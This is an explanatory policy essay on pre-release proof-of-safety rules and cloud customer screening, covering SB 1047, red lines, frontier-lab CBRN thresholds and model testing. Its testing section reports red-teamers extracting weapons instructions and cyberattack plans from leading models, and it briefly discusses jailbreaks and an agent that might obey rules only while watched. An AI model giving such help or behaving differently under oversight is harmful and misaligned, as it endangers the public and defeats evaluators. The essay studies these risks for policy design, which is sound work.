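# Proof of safety before AI model release, and customer screening by cloud computing providers

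## The two requirements and a bill that contained both

A proof-of-safety requirement allows the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model to release it only after showing that it meets a stated safety standard. Proposals for the most capable models would require the developer to show that the model cannot break specified laws and cannot help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, would state the standard as "red lines", behaviours that a system must never show. Compute screening would require companies that rent out the chips on which developers train and run their models to check who their customers are and, in some versions, what those customers run. California's legislature put a form of both requirements into a single bill, SB 1047, which it passed in August 2024 and which Governor Gavin Newsom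 vetoed a month later.

Compute screening borrows from older practices. Under "know your customer" (KYC) rules, banks identify each client, verify the identity and judge how likely the client is to be laundering money or committing some other financial crime. Many online services look for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) among the files that users upload, and US law requires them to report what they find. SB 1047 followed the banks in checking customers rather than content.

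### How developers train and release a model

A large AI model consists of numbers called weights, which determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, the developer runs a huge body of data through the model, and software adjusts the weights slightly after each portion to bring the next outputs closer to the desired ones. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication.

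SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10^26 of these operations to train. A single chip performing 10^15 operations per second, roughly the rated speed of a leading AI chip in 2024, would need about 3,200 years to finish. A hundred thousand such chips would need eleven and a half days, though in practice they would take longer because chips in a large group spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. Training at this scale therefore takes place in data centres that hold many thousands of chips on a fast network. Some developers buy the chips and build the data centre themselves. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, explains in an introduction to the subject that many others rent. The companies they rent from include Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

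A developer can offer a finished model as a service or publish its weights. With a service, the weights stay on the company's machines and users send in requests over the internet. The company can filter the answers, watch for misuse, close an account or withdraw the model. A model with published weights is called an open-weight model. Anyone can download it, run it on their own hardware and alter it, including by training it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer cannot recall the copies, so its last chance to prevent harm by withholding the model is before release.

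### Why the two duties go together

A proof-of-safety requirement is meant to stop a dangerous model from reaching the public. It works on developers who submit to review. A company that trains a model quietly, or in a country with no such rule, never submits test results, and a regulator may not know that the model exists. But the company still needs chips, and unless it owns them, it must rent them. Compute screening is meant to make that rental visible.

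Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, two policy researchers, worked out a scheme of this kind in 2023, and BlueDot Impact describes how one would run. The provider would keep records on each customer, draw up a risk profile, and report anything suspicious to the government, such as a developer using far more computing power than its stated project needs. The government might also gain the power to make the provider cut off a customer. BlueDot Impact points out that these records could support other rules, such as mandatory safety testing. Officials could use them to identify who has rented enough chips to train a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and ask that customer for a safety assessment.

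Using both requirements together still leaves gaps. A developer with its own data centre has no provider to check it, and the largest developers are the most likely to own data centres. Running a finished model also takes far less computing power than training it, so a person who downloads a dangerous open-weight model can use it without renting enough computing power to attract attention. Customer checks add most against a developer that can afford to train a frontier model, lacks the money or time to build a data centre, and is unwilling to disclose what it is doing.

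### The models and harms that SB 1047 covered

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The bill changed considerably over the next six months. The version that reached the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, based on the average market price of cloud computing when training began. A company that further trained, or fine-tuned, a covered model became a developer in its own right if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could reset the operation thresholds every year, while the dollar thresholds would change only with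 inflation.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis of an early version of the bill, gives Wiener's reasons for choosing 10^26 operations. The largest models of the time had probably taken about 10^25 operations to train. Tests on them had found "warning signs" but no hazardous capabilities, and Wiener argued that only testing could rule out such capabilities in the next generation. President Biden's executive order on AI had already used 10^26 to decide which companies must report to the federal government.

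The duties turned on "critical harm", which a covered model had to cause or "materially enable". The legislature listed four kinds:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that the model carries out or gives precise instructions for;
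- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime under California's Penal Code if a person did it with intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The third item is the closest SB 1047 came to a rule that a model must not break the law, but it was much narrower than such a rule. A model that defrauded a thousand pensioners of their savings would have fallen outside it, because the damage would not reach $500 million. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supported the bill, thought the figure far too high and doubted that preliminary testing could show whether a model's cyberattacks would do $500 million of damage or $50 million.

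Harm did not count if it came from information that "an ordinary person" could reasonably find in public without the model. The drafters wanted to target what specialists call uplift, the difference a model makes compared with the tools people already have. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the sponsors, gives the example of a model that draws together obscure virology papers, as an expert might, and so enables someone to assemble and release a bioweapon. That harm would count because an ordinary person could not have made use of the papers, even though each one is public.

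### From proof of safety to reasonable care

The March 2024 version came closest to a true proof-of-safety requirement. Before training began, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", a finding that the developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. The finding had to leave a margin for safety and allow for later modifications by other people. The developer would certify it under penalty of perjury.

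Even at its strictest, SB 1047 did not make proof of safety a condition of release. A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce misread the bill when it called the pre-training requirement a catch-22, on the grounds that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee replied, a developer had only to determine *whether* it could make the finding, and the committee's staff expected that most could not before training. Those developers could go ahead with safeguards in place and test again afterwards. They could even release the model without the finding, so long as no unreasonable risk remained that someone would use it to cause a critical harm.

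In April Wiener made the determination optional and renamed it a "limited duty exemption". Developers who did not claim the exemption had to write a safety and security protocol, a document setting out their tests and protections. Under the April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), this protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability, or that its safeguards would be enough to prevent critical harm. Amendments removed the exemption in June and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill in August.

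According to Calvin, the August change was made because models can behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm. Reasonable care is also the usual standard in American negligence law, which requires a person to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. Under reasonable assurance, a court would consider whether the evidence justifies confidence that the model is safe, whereas under reasonable care it would consider the developer's conduct. A company that ran the tests a prudent competitor would have run would have taken reasonable care, even if those tests missed a danger. The final text listed what a court should weigh, including the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the company had followed it and how it compared with the protocols of developers of similar models.

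Under the resulting procedure, before training a model the developer had to protect it against theft, build in the ability to shut it down, and publish its protocol with sensitive passages removed. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, keep records of its tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. Apart from these procedural duties, the bill still barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026 an independent auditor would check compliance every year, and developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General.

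No official had to approve the release. The developer sent the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance up to 30 days after the model first went into use, and if the state disagreed with the company's judgement, it had to go to court. In defence of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that it would not create a licensing regime. The civil penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 per cent for a repeated violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those limits come to $10 million and $30 million. The penalty applied only where a violation had caused actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, although the Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction.

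### What operators of computing clusters had to do

The bill required anyone operating a "computing cluster" to carry out the customer checks once a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. It defined a computing cluster as a set of machines that could be used to train AI, were joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster completes 10^26 operations in a million seconds, the eleven and a half days mentioned above.

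The operator then had to obtain the customer's identity and business purpose, an email address and telephone number, and the means and source of payment, including card numbers, account numbers and cryptocurrency wallet addresses. It also had to assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. Each time a customer returned for that much computing power, the operator had to confirm the information and repeat the assessment. It had to log the IP addresses the customer connected from, with dates and times, keep records of its checks for seven years, and give them to the Attorney General on request. It also had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or operate models.

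The operator had to carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks and be able to shut off a customer's computing. It did not have to look at the customer's data or code, turn anyone away, or report a suspicious customer unless the Attorney General asked. Nor did it have to find out whether a customer who meant to train a covered model had written a safety protocol. The link between the two halves of SB 1047 was the Attorney General's office, which could have compared operators' records with developers' statements to find customers who had not submitted one, but the bill did not require anyone to do so.

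The size threshold also left a gap. A cluster a tenth as fast as the threshold could feasibly have completed 10^26 operations in about 116 days at full speed, and its operator would have had no duties. The penalties were small by industry standards. An operator would have faced up to $50,000 for a first violation, which is a few minutes' revenue for a large cloud company, and up to $100,000 for later ones, with a ceiling of $10 million for related violations.

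### Support, opposition and the veto

Much of the argument over SB 1047 concerned whether the danger was real. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, wrote that the bill forced developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats". The Senate committee's staff answered by citing a one-sentence statement from 2023, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers behind modern AI, endorsed the bill itself. These are opinions, if weighty ones, and Wiener conceded that no existing model had the capabilities he feared. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes models that have since found and exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. Both examples support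 SB 1047's concern with cyberattacks, but they have no bearing on whether models help people make weapons.

Supporters also pointed out that the companies had already promised much of what the bill required. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had committed at the White House to testing their systems before release. In a letter reported in Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why a promise might not be enough. Some companies had no safety protocol or were vague about theirs, he wrote, and nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its protocol. Anthropic concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it still found parts of the bill "concerning or ambiguous", according to West Hawaii Today's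 *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024).

The harder objections concerned what a developer can know and control. EFF (2024), a digital-rights group, gave the example of a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The harm lies in the link or attachment, which the model has no access to. The text may be indistinguishable from marketing, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write any emails. SB 1047's threshold for critical harms was high enough to exclude most such cases, but any rule that a model must never assist in a crime would face the same problem. In August an industry coalition compared developers to engine makers, saying the bill would hold them "automatically liable" for harm from products that others had built around their engines. This overstated developers' liability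 under the final text, which made them answerable only for harm that their models had caused or materially enabled, and let them point to the care they had taken.

In the same letter, published by CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, the coalition attacked the customer checks as intrusive. Operators would have to collect personal data and predict what a customer intended to do. EFF had raised the privacy problem in March. The legislature partly addressed it by letting operators accept a corporate customer's company contact details in place of an individual's. Operators still had to predict customers' intentions, and the bill gave no guidance on how to judge a customer who lied.

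The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August, and the Senate gave final approval the next day. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His main objection, in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), was that it regulated models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and so imposed strict standards on even a large model's most basic functions. He wanted regulation to be based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He mentioned the duties on providers of computing power when he summarised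 the bill, but none of his reasons for the veto concerned them.

The point about size is a strong one, because training gets cheaper as methods improve. The bill fixed the floor at $100 million, so a later model with the same dangerous abilities at half the cost would have escaped. But that is a reason to set a better threshold, and the veto left models of every size without any such duty. The point about settings is weaker for the harms that SB 1047 addressed, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon can ask a general-purpose chatbot in a setting that no regulator would class as high-risk. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) similarly argued that a state that allows unsafe models and then restricts what people may do with them cannot enforce the restriction on the users or on the models.

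After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a framework for frontier models, and Wiener drew on its report for a second bill. Newsom signed that bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), on 29 September 2025. It requires developers of models above the same threshold of 10^26 operations to publish a report with each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 omits the vetoed bill's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, its annual audits and its shutdown requirement, and it does not require operators of computing clusters to identify their customers.

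## Stating which laws and weapons rules a model must not break

SB 1047 described harms, such as mass casualties from a weapon, and left each developer to work out which model answers or actions might lead to them. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers might justify releasing advanced systems, calls requirements like the bill's "positive safety determination" nebulous because nobody had specified what the evidence should look like. A regulator judging a model before release also has no harm to point to yet. The rule therefore has to describe behaviour that a tester can look for.

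### Russell's red lines

Russell (2024), in *AI*, a talk to safety researchers, argued that it makes little sense to demand proof that a system is "safe", because the word is too general and its meaning varies with context and culture. He proposed that regulators clearly define specific behaviours that are obviously unsafe and require developers to prove in advance that their systems will not show them. His examples were copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers, and advising terrorists on building biological weapons. Ideally, the definitions would be clear enough for software to detect violations automatically. As a backup, he suggested a detector that nobody can remove and an off switch.

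Russell and eight co-authors developed the idea in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*. They distinguish bans on uses, which apply to people, from bans on behaviours, which apply to the system whatever its user wants. The European Union's limits on AI video surveillance restrict a use, while a rule that an AI agent must not spy through webcams, even to carry out a legitimate request, restricts a behaviour.

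In their view, a red line should be well defined and measurable, forbid something obviously unacceptable, and apply the same way everywhere. It should also require more than a simple filter on the model's outputs. They tested nine candidates against these criteria: self-replication, breaking into computers, advice on weapons of mass destruction, physical attacks on people, impersonating a human, defamation, unauthorised surveillance, disclosing private information, and discrimination. Several fell short. Defamation law differs between countries, and so do the groups that discrimination law protects. The rule against advice on weapons of mass destruction is one of the easiest to defend in public, but it is also one of the hardest to write, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and existing knowledge.

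Campaigners for red lines have run into the same difficulty. At the UN Security Council, one representative spoke of ensuring that AI "never lowers the barriers" to prohibited weapons. Taken literally, that would rule out an AI that tutors chemistry competently. When a critic raised the wording, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who campaigns for an international agreement, disowned it and conceded that some red lines are "pretty useless" and some might do harm. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a closed session at which 76 experts from 16 countries were still discussing which risks to prohibit and how to define the lines.

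Russell wants proof of safety before release, as governments already require for medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the main reason, which is that fines, liability and criminal penalties may address some harms but cannot deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of human control. Financial penalties are also limited in size. Those in SB 1047 were only a fraction of a model's training cost, and even a penalty that bankrupted the company would not cover the damage from a pandemic.

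Companies reply that they cannot make confident statements about the safety of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Russell agrees, but blames their choice of technology. He compares them to an imaginary aviation industry that bred ever larger birds instead of building aeroplanes, then lobbied against a regulator who wanted proof that the birds would not eat passengers. The OECD post concedes that developers of current models "probably" cannot prove that the models will stay within a red line. If so, a strict rule would keep today's frontier models off the market until developers found another way to build them. Russell accepts that outcome. Someone who thinks the danger is smaller, or the benefits larger, will want a rule that existing models can pass with good safeguards, which means tolerating some failures.

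### Why existing criminal law cannot serve as the rule

Requiring models to obey existing law would not spare a legislature the work of drafting rules for them, because criminal statutes apply to persons and most depend on what the person knew or intended. For example, a vaccine manufacturer needs to know how to grow a bacterium in large quantities, a student may want to know for an exam, and a terrorist could use the same text. Under the federal biological weapons statute, the crime depends on the purpose of whoever grows the bacterium, and the model's only evidence of that purpose is what the user chooses to type.

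The federal law on teaching people to make weapons has the same feature. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* explains that it is a crime to teach someone to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction if the teacher intends the instruction to be used for a federal crime of violence, or knows that the recipient intends to use it that way. The law took three Congresses to pass, partly because of concerns about free speech, and the Justice Department had reported that terrorists' "cookbooks" were readily available. The statute punishes criminal purpose rather than the sharing of information itself. Applied literally to a chatbot, it would forbid almost nothing, because a model with no intent of its own could give complete instructions to any user who didn't admit to a violent plan.

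A rule that a model must not break the law also has to specify whose law, because a model on the internet answers users in many countries at once. The United States Code's *Use of weapons of mass destruction* (2012) covers attacks on Americans abroad, but for attacks inside the country it adds conditions, such as that the attacker used the mail or a facility of interstate commerce. These conditions determine whether a federal court can hear the case and have no bearing on how dangerous a model is. The United States Code's *Participation in nuclear and weapons of mass destruction threats* also extends to conduct outside the country.

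Nuclear weapons are a partial exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts the information itself. Data on designing and making the weapons stays restricted until the government declassifies it. This is closer to a rule about what a model may output, but a developer without security clearance cannot know exactly which outputs to forbid. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with frontier AI laws, says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

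The table sets out what each law covers and what a tester could look for in its place.

| Federal law | Conduct | What makes it a crime | What a tester could look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons (18 U.S.C. 175) | Developing, acquiring or possessing a biological agent or toxin | The person knowingly does so for use as a weapon | Practical help with producing listed agents |
| Chemical weapons (18 U.S.C. 229) | Developing, acquiring, possessing or using a toxic chemical | The person has no peaceful or other permitted purpose | Practical help with making listed chemicals |
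| Teaching weapons-making (18 U.S.C. 842(p)) | Giving instruction on explosives or weapons of mass destruction | The teacher intends a violent federal crime, or knows that the recipient does | Continued help after a user states a violent plan |
| Support for weapons programmes (18 U.S.C. 832) | Joining or supporting the weapons programme of a foreign terrorist power | The person joins wilfully or gives support knowingly | Continued help after a user reveals such a link |
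| Nuclear secrets (Atomic Energy Act) | Disclosing restricted data | The person intends, or has reason to expect, harm to the United States or advantage to a foreign nation | Answers that reviewers with clearance recognise as restricted |

Drafters can avoid the question of intent by asking whether the model's conduct would be a crime if a human did it, as SB 1047 did. OpenAI uses the same test in its governance framework for models that act on their own, but only for murder, assault, extortion and theft. The test works much better for acts that an observer can recognise from outside than for advice, because whether advice is criminal often depends on who receives it.

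### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law place duties directly on AI agents, without giving them the rights of legal persons, and that developers design agents to comply. It defines AI agents as systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. Such an agent could do many things that would be illegal if a human did them, such as emptying a stranger's bank account because the agent's owner told it to. Under the proposal, the agent should refuse an illegal order even from its owner. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that governments should verify that agents are designed to obey the law before entrusting them with official power.

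In the discussion under *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier post by O'Keefe, a commenter objected that few laws are worth building into an AI, because a system that follows human preferences will already obey any law that is a good idea in all circumstances. O'Keefe answered that he had never meant all laws, only "some defined set" of rules. He also thought most people would rather live among agents that followed the law scrupulously than among agents that ignored it. The commenter's objection holds only if developers can already make a system follow human preferences reliably, which is at least as hard as making it follow rules. But under O'Keefe's answer, the drafter still has to define the set.

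In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) finds that comparative law already offers precedents for bodies that bear duties without full legal personality, so the legal half of the proposal could work. Hernandez Delgado's objection is technical, that an agent might follow the law while it is being tested and stop when supervision weakens.

O'Keefe and colleagues call their account "only a first step". It is most useful for crimes that an agent would commit itself, such as breaking into a computer, because a tester can set a task that creates an incentive to commit the crime and see whether the agent does. It adds little on weapons advice, because a law-following model still cannot tell whether the person asking about bacteria works for a vaccine manufacturer.

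### Three meanings of "cannot"

A rule that a model "cannot" help someone make a weapon may mean that the model lacks the ability. OpenAI relied on this for years. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that its models' own limitations had so far given the company confidence that they were safe to deploy, even without safeguards, but that it expected this to change soon. Inability is the most robust of the three meanings, because a user who tricks the model gains nothing dangerous. It is also the only one that offers much protection once a developer has published a model's weights, though someone else may add the missing ability by training the model further.

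"Cannot" may instead mean that the model has the ability but safeguards keep users from reaching it, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its answers and monitoring accounts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accepted either meaning in the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It could release a model whose capabilities were far enough below a danger threshold, or one that had passed the threshold if the required safeguards were in place. If a statute did not specify which meaning applied, a developer could claim compliance by relying on a filter, even though anyone who removed the filter would recover the full ability.

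The third meaning is numerical: the model fails less often than a stated limit. Regulators treat nuclear plants this way, requiring operators to show that the probability of an accident is extremely low. For a chatbot the limit means little until the drafter says what counts as a try. Suppose the model gives a forbidden answer to one hostile request in 10,000, and that each request is independent of the others. The chance that an attacker who sends 10,000 requests gets at least one such answer is

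1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63, or 63 per cent.

Real attackers may do better, because they learn from each refusal. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* rejects statistical error bounds as insufficient for this reason. Attackers deliberately search for jailbreaks, the prompts that get past a model's safeguards, so a developer needs the model to behave well on essentially every input. No finite set of tests can establish that without a formal mathematical proof. A drafter who settles for a limit on violations should at least base it on what a determined attacker can achieve in a stated amount of time. A limit on the share of requests that lead to violations is easier to meet if the developer has many harmless users.

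### The thresholds that OpenAI and Anthropic use

The largest developers already have written definitions of dangerous help with weapons, and a legislature would probably start from them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for biological and chemical capability. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means compared with what they could have done with the tools available in 2021. A model reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI will release a High model only with adequate safeguards. At Critical, it committed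 to halting further development until it had specified what safeguards would be adequate.

OpenAI's newer governance framework repeats these definitions almost word for word as Tiers 2 and 3, above a Tier 1 for models that add little to what a search engine provides. The *Preparedness Framework* covers events that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, while the governance framework includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Both were in use in 2026, but the wording may change. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In September the company applied the framework when it placed its Astra model at Critical for cybersecurity, according to its *Path to Astra*.

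Anthropic's thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, divide the subject in much the same way. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, describes CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and deploy them. Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed this threshold.

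CB-2 concerns new weapons. Anthropic (2026) revised it in May "to better track the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database of company policies, the earlier text described help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new text, a model meets the threshold only if it can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but it looks like more than that. A model that greatly sped up such a team without replacing its best scientists might have met the old description and would probably not meet the new one. A company can redefine its own threshold like this at any time, which is a good reason to put the definition in law.

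Crossing a capability threshold does not normally stop a release at Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes its original commitments as "if-then" commitments, under which the company would apply stricter safeguards if a model could help create dangerous weapons. These thresholds concern what a model can do, so a proof-of-safety requirement would need a separate standard for whether the safeguards work. If OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it treats the model as having crossed it, even without direct evidence. This resolves doubt against the developer, as Russell would want.

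The definitions also don't specify how much help is too much, because neither "meaningful" nor "significantly" comes with a number. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that OpenAI's High threshold could refer to a model that enables 0.01 per cent of novices or one that enables all of them. CB-1 and CB-2 cover only chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological capability as a subject for research, with no threshold. A statute that borrowed the companies' definitions would therefore not cover radiological or nuclear weapons, even if its title said "CBRN".

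### From a broad ban to a testable rule

A rule that an AI system must not help anyone develop a biological weapon is too broad for testers to apply, since any biology textbook helps a little, so drafters have to make it more specific. The OECD post offers a narrower version, in which the system must never give an unauthorised user detailed, actionable assistance associated with real bioweapons processes. Its method for refining the rule further is to describe some answers that are definitely acceptable and some that are definitely not, then work through cases until the grey area is negligible.

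The class of forbidden outputs needs most of that work. Detail alone is a poor guide to what to forbid, because OpenAI's examples for Tier 1, its lowest tier, include step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. A drafter could limit the rule to listed pathogens, toxins and stages of work. An answer would break the rule if a panel of experts judged that it would let a person with basic training complete a listed stage that they could not complete using public sources. The list of stages could guide an attacker, so the legislature would have to leave it to an agency that can keep it confidential.

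The drafter can define users by whether the developer has verified them, rather than by their intent, which the developer cannot observe. The rule would protect against anyone whose identity and employer the developer has not verified, so a user would gain nothing by falsely claiming to work on vaccines. But honest researchers without an institution would lose access, and a verified user might still be malicious.

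The conditions should match how people will really use the model. They would include requests in any language, requests split between several accounts, and any search engine or laboratory software that the released model can operate. Testers would also have to be free to retrain an open-weight model, since users will be. Exceptions would cover diagnosis, treatment, vaccination and laboratory safety. The drafter should define them by what the answer contains, because attackers could exploit an exception for medical purposes by falsely claiming such a purpose in their requests.

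With a limit on failures, the rule might read:

> A developer may release a model only after showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that a skilled tester without verified access has at most a 1 in 100 chance of obtaining a prohibited answer in 100 hours of trying. An answer is prohibited if an expert panel judges that it would enable someone with basic laboratory training to complete a listed stage of work on a listed pathogen or toxin, and that person could not do so from public sources. Testers may use any language, several accounts and every tool available to users. General information on diagnosis, treatment, vaccination and laboratory safety is not prohibited.

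The figures in this draft are only illustrative, but they determine how much testing a developer must do and how much risk remains. If no tester succeeds, the developer needs 299 independent attempts to support the claim, because 0.99^299 is just under 5 per cent. At 100 hours each, that is 29,900 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work for one person. A limit of 1 in 1,000 would take about 150 years of work. A large company could afford to hire enough testers for that, but it might struggle to find that many people with the skill. Under the looser limit of 1 in 100, if 500 equally skilled people with bad intentions each spent 100 hours on a model that only just passed, about five of them could expect to succeed. Scientists can estimate how much harm those five might do, but the legislature would have to decide whether to accept it.

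## Testing a model before release

A developer held to the draft rule above would start with cheaper tests than 29,900 hours of attacks. Testers can give the model an exam, then ask weapons specialists to try to get dangerous help from it. If the model does well on both, an experiment with novices can measure how much it would help them in a laboratory. The last tests check the safeguards meant to keep a capable model from giving users that help.

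### Knowledge and task tests

Specialists write questions on a subject such as virology, and a program gives them to the model and marks the answers. A developer can run thousands of questions in an afternoon and compare the model's score with that of human experts. Two such tests in biology are the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes both as designed to measure factual knowledge and short tasks on a computer. In other tests, the model has to write a laboratory protocol or find out why an experiment failed.

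A low score can be good evidence that a model is safe. A model that cannot explain why a cell culture died will be little help to a novice who is trying to grow a virus. But a model trained to refuse questions about pathogens will score badly however much it knows, so testers need a version without that training. They also need to give it any search engine and software that users will have.

Frontier models no longer score badly on tests of laboratory knowledge. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, found that the best systems are up to 90 per cent better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. In late 2024 the institute first saw models write protocols that its assessors judged accurate, and laboratory work has since shown that people can carry out such protocols.

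A good score is much weaker evidence of danger. Experts write the questions in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. A written exam also doesn't test whether someone can keep a culture sterile. Exams are therefore not reliable evidence for a developer trying to show that one of today's models is harmless, or for a regulator trying to show that it is dangerous.

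### Expert red-teaming

In red-teaming, people act as attackers. A specialist in biological weapons might spend several days asking a model for help with making one, stage by stage, and judging whether the answers go beyond what public sources offer. Unlike an exam, red-teaming lets the tester follow up on a vague answer, rephrase a question that the model refused, or drop an approach that isn't working.

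The AI Security Institute employs about 100 people, among them weapons inspectors, public health researchers and codebreakers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that they have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. They have made AI systems give instructions for making chemical and biological weapons, and plan and carry out cyberattacks. A law requiring that a model never give such instructions, and accepting the institute's findings as proof, would have kept those systems off the market.

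Safeguards have improved, however. The AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart, and its experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past the later model's safeguards for certain kinds of malicious requests.

A single successful attempt to get help with weapons from a model disproves a claim that it cannot give any, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence for the claim, because a more skilled tester, or the same tester with another week, might have succeeded. Judging the model's answers is also difficult, because a specialist already knows how to make the weapon, or most of it, and has to guess whether an answer would be enough for somebody who doesn't.

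### A randomised trial with novices

The direct test is to give the model to some novices and withhold it from others. In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues ran what they describe as the largest public trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to a group that could use the internet but no AI tools. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

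Both groups worked in a stocked laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks were to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble DNA, produce a virus and measure genetic material. Together these tasks approximate reverse genetics, which means building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was a harmless one used in gene therapy. The staff set goals but gave no instructions beyond safety training. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced each one.

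The researchers had decided in advance that their main measure would be how many people completed the three central tasks: growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

Nine successes are too few to tell whether the models helped. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with the models cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

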